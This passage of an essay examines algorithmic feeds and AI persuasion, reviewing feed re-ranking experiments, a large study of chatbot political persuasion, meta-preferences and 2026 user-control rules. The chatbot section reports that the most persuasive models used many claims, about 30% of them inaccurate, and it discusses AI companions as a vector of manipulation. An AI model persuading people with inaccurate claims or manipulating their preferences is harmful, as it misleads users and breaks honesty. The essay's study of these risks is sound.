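Other researchers have altered feeds to shift attitudes in a chosen direction. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked participants' X feeds in a ten-day experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They did not need X's cooperation, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared on screen. A language model then checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

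After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues moved down an average of 85 posts a day for the first group but added only 11 a day for the second, so adding a few hostile posts had about as much effect as moving many down. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

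Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw fewer reported less. These differences had faded by the survey after the experiment. The re-ranking had no significant effect on time spent or on how often people liked or shared posts, which suggests that X could show people less hostility without losing much engagement.

A much longer experiment had similarly modest results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a study of 9,386 people, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. One promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity. Another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and a third added news from credible sources.

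Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, on empathy for the other side or on support for political violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds more a day on X.

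Chollet's argument relies on small influences adding up over years, but the experiment by Stray and colleagues showed no sign of this. Their six months of re-ranking had no more effect than seven days of it in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments promoted different posts and Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw on their phones. They expected larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since people would then influence one another and adapt what they posted.

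None of these feed studies tested what Chollet feared most, a feed deliberately given a political goal and run for years. The Facebook and X experiments compared existing commercial feeds with chronological ones. The re-ranking experiments had a political aim, but they followed rules that researchers had set in advance instead of running an optimization loop on each person. The results suggest that the feeds tested had small effects over weeks or months, but a feed built to persuade could have larger ones.

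### Persuasion by chatbots

Some people who worry about advanced AI were never very worried about social-media feeds. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an undated post on an AI-safety forum written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, called the impact of existing social-media persuasion "probably overblown". The author argued that evolution should have left untrusted strangers few easy ways to manipulate people. But friends and partners influence people far more than ads do, because people spend so much time with them, and an AI companion could have that kind of influence on millions of people at once.

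The author gave a 30% chance that a companion as influential as a charismatic partner would be possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and rated the danger from persuasion as perhaps a tenth of that from AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The author called the probabilities "very made-up", so they mainly show that someone could take AI persuasion seriously while largely dismissing Chollet's example of it.

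There is now good evidence that conversation with AI can persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement with a political statement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with one of the models, GPT-4o, remained.

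Written messages also persuaded people, though less than conversations did. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. This effect seems much larger than Nyhan's two votes in 10,000, but the measures are very different. Agreeing more with a policy statement minutes after reading an argument for it is a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

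The trial undermines Chollet's emphasis on psychological profiles. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but about 30% of claims in the most persuasive setups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The trial offers some support for Chollet's view that better AI would be more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a company could make a model noticeably more persuasive without making it larger. The newest models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable, so the trial's figures may understate how persuasive chatbots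 are now.

But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they questioned how many people would otherwise choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a machine. Feeds don't have this problem, because people already open them every day for other reasons.

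## User control of feeds, from proposal to 2026

Chollet wanted to give users control of recommender systems rather than get rid of them. According to *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, he argued in the essay that AI could be a hugely beneficial way to find information if users controlled the algorithm's objectives and used it as a tool, much like a search engine. He thought engineers had a responsibility to oppose products that take this control away and to build ones that provide it. The comparison with a search engine is imperfect, because someone who searches for "knee pain" has chosen the question, but the company still decides which answers come first.

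On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Fridman suggested that people inside Google, Facebook and Twitter might look for ways to increase engagement and create a good society at the same time. Chollet was uncomfortable with this and said that deciding to manipulate people's opinions or behaviour was "a very totalitarian mindset", even if the company meant well. He wanted platforms to offer settings instead. A YouTube or Twitter user could, for example, ask the algorithm to maximize how much and how fast they learned about a topic, taking accuracy into account. He conceded that this was "not super realistic" and would probably never happen.

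Chollet's objection to well-meaning companies is too broad. A platform influences people's behaviour whether it demotes hostile posts or promotes them because they attract comments. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. Somebody also has to choose the settings for users who never change them. Trattner (2026) makes this point in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, arguing that Facebook's newer controls cannot replace safe defaults. Chollet's objection is much stronger against a company that chooses its users' beliefs than against one that sets a sensible default and lets people change it.

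Fridman asked whether users could instead tell the system, article by article, whether they were glad to have seen something. Chollet thought such feedback, which he associated with Spotify, worked "to some extent". But the system interprets each person's choices by comparing them with everyone else's, so he expected it to work well for people with mainstream tastes and poorly for others. This feedback also gives users no control over what the algorithm optimizes for. If someone rejects many posts, a feed built for engagement will use those rejections to get better at finding posts that person will engage with.

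Chollet wanted people to state their goals and leave the details to the software. He did not think it realistic to give them a panel of technical knobs. He thought the software should act like a coach or an assistant, not a boss, and that people should be able to switch to a different algorithm if they felt it was manipulating them.

### Who defines "learning"?

Fridman replied that a checkbox for learning would still rely on an algorithm, and that somebody would have to decide what counts as learning. He had watched a documentary about the flat-Earth theory and felt he had learned a lot, but thought it might put other people off. Chollet answered that giving people control was "mostly an interface design problem".

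A feed that lets someone choose to learn astronomy still needs a way to measure whether they are learning. If it counts hours of educational video, it will favour long videos. If it relies on viewers' own reports of whether they learned something, it will favour videos that leave them feeling well informed, and a persuasive flat-Earth film might score well. Quizzes would be a better measure, but few people want to take one after every video, and somebody would have to write the questions.

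Still, engagement is also an imperfect measure that somebody chose, so the objection doesn't make user control worse than the existing arrangement. The freedom to switch algorithms would also help, because a user who disliked one company's idea of learning could try another's. Outsiders can re-rank a feed without the platform's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X with a browser extension. But Stray and colleagues could not change what their participants saw on phones, so switching may often require the platform's cooperation.

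Switching also depends on users noticing that something is wrong, so it is better protection against an irritating algorithm than against a persuasive one.

### Preferences the feed has already changed

A user might join a platform for gardening tips, spend a year looking at outraged political posts and come to prefer them. If the platform then asks what the feed should show, the user may ask for more outrage. Doing so would respect the user's current wishes, but the feed helped create them.

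*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a system needs to know people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Two people may click on exactly the same things, but one may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a "guilty pleasure", while the other is glad to enjoy it, which they call a "righteous pleasure".

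On this view, a preference shift is not bad merely because a recommender caused it. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would benefit from a cookery feed that changed this taste. Ashton and Franklin therefore criticize the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested, which treats the preferences people would develop under random recommendations as the natural ones. This penalty can discourage changes that users want. Ashton and Franklin also argue that people care how their preferences change. People generally welcome changes that come from their own learning, whereas manipulation happens without their permission.

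They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This would require predicting how a post will change a particular person, which is much harder than predicting a click. The experiments on real feeds have mostly measured average effects on groups. They also suggest, more practically, that the system could show people what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether it is right.

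Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could try to change meta-preferences too, and then get the user's consent to everything else. They do not settle how easy that would be.

The problem is probably worst in politics, the area that worried Chollet most. People tend to be proud of beliefs that are part of their identity, so someone whose feed has made them more partisan may well approve of the change. Platforms could ask new users about their goals before the feed can influence them, but people also outgrow old goals for good reasons.

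### Leaving the algorithmic feed

User control of a feed can mean leaving the algorithmic feed altogether, keeping it but choosing topics, or choosing its objective, as Chollet wanted. Recent laws and settlements have mostly concerned the right to leave.

Facebook users can already choose a feed without recommendations. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, describes a "Following" feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

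Instagram plans to start introducing a similar option for Americans aged 13 to 17 in December 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. Teenagers will be able to turn off recommendations in their home feed, in Reels (Instagram's short videos) or in both, and see only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. Parents who supervise a teenager's account will be able to make the chronological feed the default, though the teenager can still open the algorithmic one.

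The option is part of an agreement that Meta (2026) announced in August with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories and the District of Columbia. This agreement and a separate one with Texas could together cost Meta about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Good Morning America reported that, when Meta announced the agreement, the changes covered only participating states and territories and still needed a judge's approval.

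Australia's government wants to give this choice to everyone over 16 (it already bans younger children from social media). Under its "My Feed, My Way" proposal, platforms would have to tell new and existing users that they can choose between personalized recommendations and posts from accounts they follow. Jungco (2026) reported in September, in *Australia Makes Social Media Algorithms Optional*, that companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to AU$109.2 million (roughly US$79 million). On 24 November the plan was still a bill. The government had just agreed to amendments to win the support of the Australian Greens, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation*. US authorities opposed the plan, citing concerns about censorship and control over American companies.

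The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already includes a related rule. Trattner explains that under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. That version need not be chronological, so a platform could show everyone whatever is most popular. Chollet criticized a similar approach in 2019, when he called Twitter's popularity-driven news recommendations "the worst garbage". Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them easily, but the article doesn't entitle them to write a new objective.

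A chronological feed largely prevents a platform from adjusting the order of posts to each person's reactions. But the X experiment suggested that it may not undo the effects the algorithm has already had. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, people with a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Opting out also doesn't give users what Chollet wanted, which was an algorithm that worked for them.

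### Choosing topics

Meta has gone further in giving users control over topics. It introduced "Your Algorithm" for Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and extended it to other parts of Instagram in June 2026, according to Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe in their own words what they wanted to see more or less of. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, and Sunil quotes Meta's promise that recommendations adapt "within the same session".

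Users can also edit a list of interests that Facebook has inferred from their activity, much as Ashton and Franklin suggested. If they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

Meta combines these instructions with the ranking signals it already uses, Trattner notes. When a user adds an interest, Facebook gives it extra weight only for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta says the older "Show more" and "Show less" buttons also work temporarily, raising or lowering the ranking scores of a post and similar posts.

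The earlier made-up example shows why this differs from choosing an objective. The cousin's holiday photo scored 0.15 and the angry political post 0.29. Suppose the user asks for less politics and the system halves the score of every political post. The angry post drops to 0.145, so the photo ranks first. But an even angrier post, with a 4% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a comment, would score 0.04 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.44. Halved to 0.22, it would still rank above the photo. The user sees fewer political posts, but those that remain are the most likely to start an argument.

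A user's later behaviour can also undermine an instruction. Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. If the reader removes the topic and then opens one related article, the system needs a rule for whether the instruction or the click counts for more. Trattner wants an explicit removal or pause to last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend that users' feedback have lasting effects.

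Meta describes how the controls are supposed to work, but not how much they change a typical feed. Trattner proposes checking whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears, compared with a suitable baseline. Researchers could do this by giving randomly selected users the same instruction and following their feeds for several months. A lasting change would matter more than a quick one, because a feed that changes for an afternoon and then drifts back gives the user very little control.

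### Choosing the objective

Facebook's new controls come closer to Chollet's proposal than its old buttons did, because people can describe what they want in ordinary language. A user could type "help me understand the budget debate without making me angry". But Meta presents the tool as a way to ask for more or less of something, not to replace the feed's objective. It still describes Facebook's ranking models as helping to select "content you're most likely to engage with".

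Meta has also changed what it measures. Recommender systems usually learn from watch time, likes and shares, as Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) acknowledges, so the company asked randomly chosen viewers in its video feeds how well a video matched their interests. Their answers are better evidence of what people want than watch time alone. But Meta chose the question, and it hoped that better matches would make people return more often. A guilty pleasure can also match someone's interests perfectly, so asking whether viewers wanted to stay interested in such videos would have come closer to measuring their meta-preferences.

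Chollet's idea has become much easier to build since 2019. A language model like the one Piccardi and colleagues used could score posts against a goal the user had written. Fridman's objection would still apply, since the model would need some standard for judging whether a post helps someone learn. But users could at least read the model's explanation and correct it.

The remaining obstacle is mostly commercial and varies with what users ask for. Requests for less hostility may have little effect on a platform's revenue, since re-ranking hostile posts on X did not significantly change how much time people spent there. A user who asks the feed to help them spend less time on the app is asking the company to give up advertising revenue. Meta agreed to something like this for American teenagers in a settlement with 52 attorneys general. They are getting a default limit of two hours a day across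 Instagram and Facebook, which they need a parent's permission to turn off, according to Good Morning America.
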